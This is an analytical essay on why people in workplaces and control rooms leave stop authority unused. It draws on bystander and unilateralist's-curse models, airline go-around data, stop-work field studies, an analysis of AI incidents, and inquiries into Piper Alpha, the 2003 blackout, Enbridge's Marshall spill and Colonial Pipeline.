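Delay is another problem, which experiments with a single simultaneous choice can't show. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that gave groups of three two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 per cent of groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those the volunteer came forward only at the last moment, which could be too late to stop a runaway reaction. In an earlier experiment by Otsubo and Rapoport, however, also with a time limit, groups of nine volunteered sooner than theory predicted.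 *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* (2021) likewise reported that people in need received help earlier, and more often, in larger groups. It suggests that bystanders are a mixture of selfish and altruistic people, so a larger group is more likely to include an altruist.

The purpose of the task also seems to matter. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports an experiment that hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate user comments for hate speech. Each worker could then volunteer to rate another 30 comments, and if at least one did, everyone in the team earned €0.90. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When the researchers told other workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the payment, team size did affect volunteering. Workers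 were also more willing to volunteer if they thought someone else would, whereas free riders would be less willing.

A halt usually has a purpose beyond pay, so these results give some reason to expect more stopping than Diekmann's equation predicts. But the volunteers in these games knew that their act would help, and none of them had to explain to a manager why a plant was standing idle when nothing was wrong with it.

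### When several people could be wrong

Doubt about the danger creates the opposite problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value independently, with some error. A harmful action goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value enough, which is more likely in a larger group.

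In their main example, the action has a true value of −1, and errors in judging it follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single person wrongly judges the action worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. The same mathematics applies to needless stops, where any one person can block something that the others want to continue. If 30 workers hear a harmless noise, each has a 3 per cent chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one, and each can stop the line, there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody will.

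The calculation assumes that people make errors independently. Thirty people who rely on the same faulty gauge will tend to be wrong together, so extra people with stop authority would add fewer needless stops than the calculation predicts, but also catch fewer real dangers.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should talk to one another, hold a vote, or defer to a rule about who decides. If they can't communicate, each should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In another of their examples, someone in a group of two who share the power should act only if they estimate the value of acting at 0.54 or more. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. But they add that more deference would make things worse in a group that already leans too far against acting alone.

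The operator with a 21 per cent threshold is in such a group. Private costs suppress far too many halts there, and a mistaken colleague's boldness might even help. Once an organisation removes those costs, the curse becomes the main concern. Thirty people who can each stop a line, with nothing to lose by doing so, might stop it constantly. An organisation that wants to remove the private costs of halting therefore has reason to add a quick check by a second person, or to limit who can order a full stop.

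### What the formulas leave out

An operator rarely knows *p*. A strange vibration might mean a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident or a 30 per cent chance, with both equally likely. The average is about 15 per cent, which is enough for the organisation to want a halt but not for the operator in the example. Ten more minutes of checking might show which figure is right, but the formulas leave out the value of waiting because they assume the operator must halt now or not at all.

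Uncertainty also affects blame. Someone who ignores a clear alarm is almost sure to be blamed, and if *d* is 1 the threshold falls to 11 per cent. If the only warning was a faint noise, *d* might be 0.1 and the threshold 62.5 per cent. Operators may therefore have the least reason to act when the signs are ambiguous, which is when their judgement matters most. But losing 40 weeks' pay may hurt far more than ten times as much as losing four, in which case a cautious operator would halt sooner than the formula predicts.

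The formulas also ignore the past. In principle, money already spent shouldn't affect a decision to stop, but Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, argued that it does. Staw asked 240 business students to act as executives. Some chose which of two product lines should receive extra investment, and others were told that someone else had chosen. After seeing five years of results, they divided a further $20 million. Students put the most money into the chosen line when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. This pattern, which Staw called escalating commitment, suggests that the manager who started a process may be the wrong person to decide whether to stop it.

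Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the scenario to 365 people and found no effect of personal responsibility; participants put more money into the more successful product. But they left out a step in which the original students who made the first choice also had to justify it, which may have strengthened their commitment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the first investment. Personal responsibility probably matters in some settings, but an organisation can't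 count on a newly appointed manager being much readier to stop.

Persisting can also improve a decision-maker's reputation. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they increased their commitment after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. An operator who abandons a half-finished job may therefore look worse than one who refuses to start it, which would add to *c* when *c* is already high.

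Loyalty can make an operator more or less willing to stop. Someone loyal to a team that badly wants to finish may tolerate more danger. But most people would be horrified to see a colleague killed, and the formula assumes an operator who cares only about pay and punishment. Suppose that an accident would distress the operator as much as losing *w* weeks' pay, whether or not anyone blamed them. Adding *w* to the bottom of the fraction gives a threshold of *(c + a)/(d·B + a + w)*. This falls to 1 per cent when *w* is 476, or about nine years' pay, which is not an unreasonable figure when a life is in danger. The model is therefore most plausible where the harm would be financial or would fall on strangers.

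Many processes also allow a partial response, such as slowing down. Suppose that running the plant slowly costs the organisation $40,000 and halves the chance of an accident. The organisation should then slow down when the danger exceeds 0.4 per cent and halt when it exceeds 1.6 per cent. If slowing down costs the operator only half a week's pay, they will do it at 5 per cent. But they will now order a full halt only above 32 per cent, instead of 21 per cent, because slowing down has already removed half of their risk of blame. The operator will therefore slow down at dangers between 5 and 21 per cent, where they would previously have carried on, but also at dangers between 21 and 32 per cent, where they would previously have halted.

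## How often is stop authority used, and what do people say holds them back?

Most workplaces don't record when someone could have stopped a process but didn't, so it is hard to say how often stop authority goes unused. Airlines are the main exception, because flight recorders capture every approach to a runway and an airline can compare what its crews did with what its rules required. Evidence from other industries comes mostly from interviews and fieldwork, and evidence on AI comes from a public catalogue of incidents. Fear of the consequences is one of several reasons people don't stop a process, and often not the main one.

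### Landings that crews should have abandoned

A pilot who is unhappy with a landing can halt it by "going around", which means adding power, climbing away and either trying again or flying elsewhere. Most airlines require a go-around if the approach is "unstable" at or below a set height, commonly 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. An approach is unstable if the wheels or flaps are not set for landing, or if the aircraft's path, speed or rate of descent is wrong.

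Crews rarely carry out that duty. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reported that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews land anyway in 95 to 97 per cent of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 350 to 400 would be unstable, but only 10 to 20 would end in the go-around that the rules require. People in the industry usually put the compliance rate at 3 per cent. A couple of airlines told the project privately that their rate was close to 100 per cent, so low compliance isn't inevitable.

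The go-around rate depends on which approaches count as unstable. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which recommends safety measures to airlines, uses its own criteria. CAST's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) put the rate below 5 per cent for unstable approaches in general and at 18 per cent, after a recent rise, for those it calls egregious. Crews evidently respond to larger deviations, but they still continue more than four in five egregious approaches.

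Most of these landings end without harm, so they aren't missed stops in the sense used here. Pilots who remembered landing from an unstable approach mostly described the landing as normal. Going around has its own dangers. About one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running short of fuel. Pilots also get little practice, since a short-haul pilot may go around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years.

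Blajev and Curtis nevertheless estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. That may be too high, because analysts judged that crews could have avoided 83 per cent of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and the estimate applies that figure to every accident during approach and landing. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports in *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* that unstable approaches contributed to 26 per cent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. If about 65 per cent of accidents happen in those phases, as Blajev and Curtis say, perfect compliance with the rule for unstable approaches would prevent at most about 17 per cent of all accidents. Crews could prevent more by also going around when a stable approach goes wrong just above the runway, which is how about half of landing excursions begin.

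### What pilots gave as their reasons

The Presage Group, where Curtis worked, ran an online survey for the project that 2,340 pilots around the world completed. Presage asked them to recall in detail the last time their aircraft had been unstable at or below the required height. Over the previous five years, 27 per cent had always gone around in that situation and 21 per cent had always landed. Presage randomly assigned the others, who had done both, to recall either a go-around or a landing. Comparing these two randomly assigned groups addresses the objection that cautious pilots go around and bold ones land, because each group should contain both kinds of pilot.

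The comparison can't control for differences between the approaches. Pilots recalling a go-around more often reported wind shear (20 per cent, against 13 per cent of those recalling a landing), poor visibility (19 against 10) and a wet, icy or otherwise contaminated runway (12 against 6). Both groups also knew how the flight had ended when they answered, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it seemed at the time.

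Respondents rated on a scale from 1 to 4 how strongly various things had influenced the decision. These are the averages for the two randomly assigned groups.

| Influence on the decision | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Instability of the aircraft | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Experience | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Crew competence | 2.09 | 2.18 |
| Peer or professional pressure to land | 1.55 | 1.81 |
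| Reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Commercial pressure, such as passengers' connections | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Company pressure to land | 1.27 | 1.25 |

The two groups differed by far the most in how much the instability itself mattered to them. On a separate six-point scale, pilots who went around rated it 4.20 for being risky or unmanageable, while those who landed rated it 2.36. The pilots who landed seem to have relied mainly on experience and on the competence of the crew. Pressure from colleagues and the inconvenience of going around, both burdens that fall on the pilot who stops, also made some difference but scored well below experience.

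Few pilots had reason to fear formal punishment for going around, and management's incentives already favoured it, though not very strongly. Depending on the group, only 3 to 7 per cent said their company reprimands pilots for going around, while 43 to 50 per cent said it reprimands them for unstable approaches. Pilots who went around reported strong support from their company afterwards (5.17 out of 6) and hardly any criticism (1.48).

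How the pilots interacted may have mattered more. Among those who went around, 56 per cent recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. The prompting could have caused the go-around, or a worse approach could have caused both. Pilots who landed were also more likely to say that the captain's authority had inhibited them. Yet the two randomly assigned groups were almost equally willing, in general, to challenge other crew members (4.92 and 4.96 out of 6). Any timidity therefore seems to have come more from the situation than from the pilots' character.

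On average, the pilots who landed leaned towards agreeing that they should not have made the decision they did (4.15 out of 6, against 1.43 for those who went around), even though their landings had mostly gone well. This suggests that they had not simply made a sound judgement about an overly strict rule.

### Managers who do not know the rate

The project also surveyed managers responsible for go-around policy or for the daily quality of flight operations. Only 27 per cent of the 128 managers estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their estimates averaged 20 per cent, several times the true figure. Those who gave a rate for their own airline put it at 34 per cent on average. About 37 per cent disagreed that they debrief every crew that breaks the rule, so a crew that lands from an unstable approach may never hear about it. These results may understate the problem, because only 164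 of the 880 people who visited the survey page completed it, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest.

Many airlines also require a go-around when an approach breaks any one of the criteria, but set their monitoring software to report it only if it breaks more than one. Pilots can reasonably infer that management doesn't much mind the smaller deviations, and each uneventful landing after such an approach makes it easier to justify continuing the next one. Blajev and Curtis call the result "normalisation of deviance", meaning that a group comes to treat breaking its own rules as ordinary.

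### What changed when airlines changed the rules

Blajev and Curtis recommended that airlines adopt no-fault policies, which let pilots go around without fear of blame. Such a policy may reassure a pilot who is unsure how the company will react. But few pilots reported being reprimanded for going around, so the policy alone is unlikely to raise the 3 per cent rate very far. Blajev and Curtis thought the single most effective measure could be equipment that detects an unstable approach and announces it in the cockpit, though this recommendation was not based on a trial. With an automatic warning, a junior pilot would not have to contradict the captain to point out the problem.

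They also suspected that the rule itself was part of the problem. Elsewhere in the survey, pilots read about a hypothetical landing with randomly varied wind, runway length and braking conditions, and said how large a deviation would make them go around by their own standards. The pilots wanted the aircraft to be on the right path by about 800 feet, but thought they could still correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. They were much stricter when braking would be poor. A single limit for all conditions will therefore seem excessive to many pilots landing on a long, dry runway.

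Air Canada acted on this idea, according to its *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, a set of slides with figures up to 2023. The airline kept 500 feet as the height by which an approach should be stable, but set 200 feet as the height below which an unstable approach could not continue. It also wrote new procedures for what the pilots say to each other. Its rate of unstable approaches that continued to landing fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36. The airline calls this a 74 per cent reduction, though its own figures give 67 per cent.

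Some of that fall may come from the new definition, since a crew that is unstable at 500 feet but stable by 200 no longer breaks the rule. But the rate of landings at high speed also fell, from 1.58 to 0.31, and the rate of long flares, in which the aircraft floats too far along the runway before touching down, fell from 3.25 to 1.03. Moving the height limit can't directly explain these improvements, so the crews were probably flying better. Emptier skies may also have helped, since the airline introduced its changes during the pandemic.

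Air Canada also set a limit on how far along the runway an aircraft may touch down. Between 2021 and 2023 it recorded 153 landings beyond 3,000 feet, of which only two were beyond the new limit. A 3,000-foot limit would have required a go-around in all 153. The airline therefore improved compliance partly by requiring fewer go-arounds. That is sensible if the other 151 would have been needless, but a better compliance rate doesn't necessarily show that pilots are more willing to stop.

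### Stop-work schemes

Many companies in high-risk industries tell their workers that anybody may stop an unsafe job, and often have them sign a pledge to stop one. Nothing automatically records the times when workers let an unsafe job continue, so researchers have had to ask them what holds them back, or go and watch.

Weber and colleagues held focus groups on stop authority in 2018, and the title of their paper quotes a participant's complaint, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) summarise the findings in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*. Some workers were afraid of how others would react, or doubted that anyone would find them credible. Job security, experience and disagreements about whether the work was dangerous also mattered. A written policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping. General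 support from managers and the team helped too.

*Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a master's thesis at Lund University, drew on interviews with six people who had worked in safety-critical industries in Western Canada. They said formal stoppages were counterproductive because they led to bureaucracy and could lead to a reprimand. Instead, they stopped unsafe work informally, for example by telling a colleague that he was standing in the line of fire. The sample is too small to show how common these worries are.

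Both studies support the usual explanation, that workers see the danger but keep quiet because speaking up could hurt them. Companies have responded with assertiveness training and policies that promise support. The training can make people more willing to challenge a superior during an exercise. But Havinga and colleagues report that crew resource management, the wider teamwork training in which airlines introduced it, has not been shown to improve safety in aviation or elsewhere. Research has also found that whether people speak up depends on who is listening and on the climate of the group, which training individuals may not change.

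For a study with colleagues, Havinga spent three months observing staff at a water utility, including six crews (ten operators) who repaired leaks and burst pipes. The researchers counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its standard team. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half the jobs observed, sometimes after only looking at the site. Crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed.

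The reasons were mostly practical. Another crew had better tools or more people, the job would outlast the operator's shift, or the work would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. In one case the leak was inside a rail corridor, where the rules required a railway observer, so the operator called the dispatchers to ask for one. The operators did not think of these as safety decisions, although a better-equipped or less tired crew would often be safer.

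Formal instructions to stop had much less effect. Crews had to complete a checklist before hazardous work and were supposed to cancel the job if they couldn't meet every requirement. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible. Some ticked it anyway and others left it blank or put a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that stopping would achieve nothing, because the next crew would have the same tools and face the same impossible item. Havinga saw a checklist requirement lead a crew to stop in only one case, the rail corridor, where a halt could bring in someone who made the job safer.

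### Is it fear, or is it the work?

Havinga and colleagues argue that their findings challenge the view that stopping is a difficult act of courage. The water crews needed someone to hand the job to, rather than assertiveness training or a special policy.

But the findings also fit the theory that negative personal consequences deter people from stopping, because at the utility there were almost none. Dispatchers expected to get some jobs back, and crews didn't have to justify their assessments. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished. The model in the previous section predicts frequent halts under these conditions, and Havinga observed them. Fear might matter much more at a company where every halt leads to an inquiry. But the study shows that such fear isn't universal, and that an organisation can avoid it without a campaign urging workers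 to be courageous.

The crews still had other reasons to keep working. Those at the most remote depot, who were more likely to hear what happened to a job they had handed over, worried about making extra work for colleagues. They disliked leaving an open hole in the road, and they felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they carried on.

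The two sides may also be counting different things. A company's register of safety stoppages would probably omit nearly everything that Havinga and colleagues observed, because the crews regarded it as ordinary scheduling. It would also omit the quiet word to a colleague that Greenshields's interviewees described. Formal records therefore probably undercount how often workers stop or change unsafe work. But Havinga and colleagues' definition is so broad that it includes a plumber whose shift is about to end. Workers who often hand over jobs might still not halt a dangerous one against a manager's wishes, and a low number of formal stoppages is only weak evidence that workers are afraid.

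Surveys measuring fear of retaliation would help settle this, but the only similar figures in these studies are the pilots' answers about reprimands. Airline pilots are a poor guide to other workers because they are highly trained and hard to replace at short notice, and they have explicit instructions to go around. A contractor who has been on a building site for a week may have much more to fear.

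### AI systems that nobody stopped

Perez studied 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The set excludes cases in which AI was only incidental, and it gives some idea of how often the power to stop is missing altogether. For the 972 incidents that involved no stop, Perez asked what could have provided one.

Perez applied a strict test for what counted as a stop. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and kept going. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

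| What was missing in the 972 incidents | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a stop was available but nobody used it | 340 | 35% |
| Legal or institutional authority to use an existing means of stopping | 506 | 52% |
| Technology that someone would have had to build | 126 | 13% |

In 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but absent in practice. Where the harm was economic, societal or informational, the gap was legal or institutional in 83 to 92 per cent of cases. Where the harm was physical, gaps of this kind accounted for only 20 per cent of cases, and the usual problem was that the technology did not exist.

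These figures are rough estimates. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents independently, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. In about 60 per cent of cases, the models agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed about roughly 485 incidents, more than the total number coded as unused stops. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

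One of Perez's own examples shows why the coding is difficult. Perez classes COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as a case of missing authority because no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. But in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use in sentencing to continue after a challenge, with some cautions. Another coder could reasonably say that the court had the power to stop the program and chose not to. Perez also treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by rule, which makes that category considerably larger.

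The database also contains only what people reported, so an engineer who notices a fault and quietly switches a system off will rarely appear in it. The share of incidents with no stop, 80 per cent, therefore doesn't measure how often people fail to stop a malfunctioning AI system. The coding didn't record why people left an available stop unused. "Available" covers a legal power as well as a switch, and whoever held either one may not have known that anything was wrong.

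### How much can private cost explain?

No study shows how often each cause accounts for an unused stop. In the AI incidents, negative personal consequences for whoever stops the system can directly explain at most the 35 per cent in which somebody could have stopped it. The true share must be smaller, because that 35 per cent also includes cases where people hadn't noticed the harm or didn't think it serious. In the remaining incidents, stopping the system would have required new authority or new technology, even if there had been no such consequences.

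Lack of authority explains very little about why pilots continue unstable approaches, since the rules require them to go around. Failure to recognise the danger explains more. Pilots who landed said that the crew had actively considered or discussed excess speed in 71 per cent of the cases in which it occurred, a wrong landing configuration in 64 per cent and a high rate of descent in 62 per cent. So roughly three or four deviations in ten may have received little attention. In the other cases, the crew landed mostly because they thought they could manage the problem. Some of those judgements were probably right, and others reflected a habit that years of uneventful landings had reinforced.

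Fear of an official reprimand can account for only a small share of decisions to continue an unstable landing. Among pilots randomly assigned to recall such a landing, 4 per cent said that their company reprimands pilots for going around. Peer pressure and the effort of another approach surely add to that share, but the survey scores for them can't be converted into a share of decisions. It is also doubtful that these personal consequences are the main reason pilots keep landing, because the pilots themselves could die in a crash. They would need to fear a reprimand very much for it to outweigh even a modest chance of crashing, so the fact that they keep landing suggests that they think the chance is tiny.

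Research on bystanders also suggests that people will accept some personal risk when a danger is obvious. Philpot and colleagues (2020), whom Perez cites, studied CCTV footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten. Stepping into a fight is riskier than pressing a red button, so the inaction at Davis station was unusual and probably wasn't due only to fear of personal consequences. The comparison is loose, though, because a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a fall is.

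This evidence relies heavily on people's accounts of their own decisions, which probably understate how much the personal consequences of stopping deter them. A pilot who would find a go-around embarrassing has a motive to decide that the approach is manageable, and may sincerely report afterwards that it seemed safe, even if the wish to avoid embarrassment influenced that judgement. Personal consequences could also account for a much larger share of cases among workers with insecure jobs, for whom the evidence so far consists of some focus groups and six interviews.

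## What happened in control rooms where the decision to stop came late, or came at once?

People explaining why they didn't stop may leave out motives they would rather not admit. Accident inquiries provide a partial check, because investigators can compare testimony with alarm logs, recorded telephone calls and equipment readings. Inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, the North American blackout of 2003 and the 2010 oil pipeline rupture at Marshall, Michigan, looked closely at halts that came late or never came. In a fourth case, Colonial Pipeline staff began to shut down the pipeline about an hour after finding a ransom note in 2021. In the first three cases, misunderstanding and waiting for orders explain more of the delay than any known objection to the cost.

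### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was a platform in the North Sea, north-east of Aberdeen. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through the same main pipeline, and gas pipes connected both to Piper Alpha. Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha and Claymore, and Texaco operated Tartan.

At about 10 pm on 6 July 1988, condensate (mainly liquid propane) leaked from pipework on Piper Alpha and exploded. Workers had probably restarted a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. A control-room operator pressed the emergency stop before escaping, and Piper Alpha's production halted almost at once, but two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, the emergency valve on Piper Alpha's oil pipeline apparently failed to close tightly, and oil from the other platforms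 flowed backwards into the fire. The burning oil heated the gas pipes until they burst, Tartan's at about 10:20, a second at 10:50 and Claymore's at 11:20. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers.

Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) puts Claymore's halt slightly earlier, 55 minutes after the first explosion.

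The managers of both platforms could stop their own production. Shortly before 10:20 they learned that Piper Alpha had exploded and was burning, and both decided to wait for instructions from Aberdeen. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarizes the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, reports that the managers didn't know how severe the fire was and assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. But the explosion had cut off communication from Piper Alpha. Nobody had trained platform managers to respond to an emergency on another company's or another crew's platform, and Piper Alpha itself had not held a full shutdown drill for three years.

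A later retelling, Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, differs in emphasis, describing crews who could see the fire but did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore. If so, they had formal authority to stop but doubted they could use it. The two accounts are compatible, since a manager who expects an order may also expect trouble for acting without one. But expecting an order is enough to explain the delay, and there is better evidence for it.

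An earlier halt might have helped less than expected. Macleod and Richardson conclude that the other platforms could not have emptied the gas pipes fast enough to make any real difference, though stopping the oil flow probably would have helped. They also consider Piper Alpha doomed once the first gas pipe burst, 20 minutes after the explosion. The managers heard about the fire near the end of those 20 minutes, so even an immediate halt would probably have come too late to prevent that rupture. It could still have weakened the oil fire and perhaps delayed the next two ruptures, giving people more time to escape.

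Money seems to have mattered more in Occidental's decision, before the fire, to keep Piper Alpha running during major construction and maintenance. The company had planned to shut it down for the work. Steve Rae, a survivor, discussed the decision at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018). He said demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider stopping production. That is one speaker's judgement 30 years later, but it fits the change of plan.

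A halt that night would have cost far less than the disaster. Rae told the same National Academies workshop that Piper Alpha's output was worth $5 million a day in 1979, when it was the most productive platform in the world. Even at that rate, an hour's halt would have delayed the production of about $210,000 of oil, and Occidental and Texaco would have borne most of the cost. Macleod and Richardson put the financial losses from the disaster at about £2 billion.

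### The North American blackout, 2003

Operators can respond to danger on a power grid by load shedding, which means cutting off some customers so that the remaining lines can carry the rest of the demand. They can't simply switch off the whole grid. If they don't shed load, one failure can cause another. When a line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which heat up and sag. A sagging line may touch a tree and disconnect too.

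This happened on 14 August 2003 in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructed the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:31 pm | A generating unit at FirstEnergy's Eastlake power station shuts down |
| 2:14 pm | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails, and the operators don't notice |
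| 3:05 pm | A major transmission line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 pm | A second line does the same |
| 3:41 pm | A third line does the same |
| About 3:46 pm | FirstEnergy and its neighbours begin to realise that its grid is in serious danger |
| 4:06 pm | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects and failures begin to spread out of control |

FirstEnergy's operators had the power to cut off customers, but for most of the afternoon they did not know they needed to. Their alarm software had failed, so no alarms appeared and the grid looked healthy. Other companies telephoned to report problems, and at 3:42 one operator told the computer support staff that the screens weren't updating. A few minutes later, cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron may have been the only way left to prevent the blackout, but nobody tried it. FirstEnergy also had no automatic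 system there to cut demand when the voltage fell.

Once the failures began to spread, they crossed much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario within seven minutes and shut down 263 power plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

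A cut of 1,500 megawatts would have been about 2.4 per cent of the power lost in the blackout. If the cut was certain to work, it would have reduced the expected loss of power whenever the chance of a blackout was above 2.4 per cent. The true threshold was probably lower, because a deliberate cut might have lasted hours instead of days. But everyone cut off would have been in northern Ohio, while most of the people who benefited lived elsewhere and would never have known. FirstEnergy would have had to justify cutting off its own customers on a summer afternoon to prevent a blackout that then didn't happen.

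The Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines, because they might otherwise hesitate. No other inquiry came as close to saying that fear of personal consequences can keep operators from halting a process. But the recommendation concerned operators in general, and the Task Force did not conclude that fear had held back the ones in Ohio.

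It attributed the delay there mainly to FirstEnergy's failure to understand the weaknesses of its own grid or see how the grid's condition was deteriorating. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report of the organisation that set reliability standards for the grid, likewise criticised operators' inability to visualise events and their inadequate emergency training. NERC also found that FirstEnergy had broken a rule requiring it to return the grid to a safe condition within 30 minutes of losing the first line. The operators hadn't noticed the failure, so they could hardly have met that deadline.

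The operators' reluctance to cut demand could have mattered only in the last 20 minutes, when they knew something was badly wrong. Even then, they may not have known how much to cut or where. A better-informed operator would have had an hour to act after the first line failed, and a smaller cut would probably have been enough at the start of that hour.

### Enbridge at Marshall, 2010

At Marshall, Michigan, the mistake was restarting a pipeline that had already stopped. The Canadian company Enbridge controlled the pipeline, its Line 6B, from a room in Edmonton, Alberta. At 5:58 pm on Sunday 25 July 2010, while operators were finishing a planned shutdown, a section of the 30-inch pipe burst in a wetland. Alarms went off in Edmonton, but the staff didn't recognise them as signs of a rupture.

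Residents near Marshall began calling the local emergency number about a smell at 9:25 that evening. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2012), nobody called Enbridge's control room until 11:17 the next morning. By then the operators had restarted the line twice. Michigan Public (2012) reported that they pumped oil into it for an hour the first time and at least 45 minutes the second.

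The staff thought the alarms came from "column separation", which happens when the pressure in a pipe falls so low that a pocket of vapour forms and breaks up the column of liquid. It can produce some of the same readings as a leak, including low pressure and a mismatch between the oil going in and the oil coming out. Pumping in more oil can close a vapour pocket, but it enlarges the spill if the pipe has burst. When the pressure failed to recover, the staff could interpret this as a reason to pump more.

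After a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, Enbridge had required staff to shut down a line if they could not establish within ten minutes what was happening on it. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) found that control-room staff had come to accept breaking this rule. They also gave too much weight to an analyst's mistaken reading of the leak-detection system and too little to plainer signs, such as a pressure of zero. They took the lack of calls from the public as evidence that the pipe was intact, although residents had been calling the local emergency number for hours.

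Staff habitually ignored the ten-minute limit, but it also had a weakness in its design. It applied only when they were uncertain, and a crew that believed the problem was column separation could feel that it already had an explanation. An hour of pumping without restoring the pressure should have undermined that belief, but under the rule the same crew had to notice that its explanation had failed.

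The NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* (2012) estimated the spill at 843,444 gallons and attributed 81 per cent of it, about 683,000 gallons, to the two restarts. If the staff had left the line off, about 160,000 gallons would have spilled. If they had stopped each restart after ten minutes, they would have pumped for 20 minutes instead of about 105 and, assuming a steady flow, spilled roughly 290,000 gallons in total, about a third of the actual amount. By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people had reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, according to the NTSB.

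By contrast, keeping the line shut would have delayed some deliveries for Enbridge and its customers and required sending someone to look at the pipe. The shutdown was already scheduled, so no operator had to order an emergency stop. Reluctance to accept the consequences of a halt is therefore a weak explanation for the restart, although the staff did have a job to finish. Column separation was also a convenient diagnosis because it let them continue with the planned restart. They might have questioned it sooner if it had required several days of inspections.

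The NTSB blamed the organisation more than any one operator, citing inadequate training in the control room and failures in how Enbridge inspected the pipe and informed the public. Its chair, Deborah Hersman, pointed out in Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* that staff on three successive shifts failed to follow the shutdown procedures. Each new crew seems to have accepted the earlier diagnosis, although a change of shift can bring in someone with no stake in it. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, also concluded that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted alarms and not followed approved procedures.

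### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

The Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the north-eastern United States. Shortly before 5 am on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note from criminals who had broken into the company's computers. The employee told a supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress a month later that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were closed.

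Blount also testified that everyone in the company, from the chief executive to field operators, had stop-work authority if they believed the safety of its systems was at risk. The supervisor therefore didn't need to wake a senior executive for permission. Blount called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision" and said that employees had done what they were trained to do.

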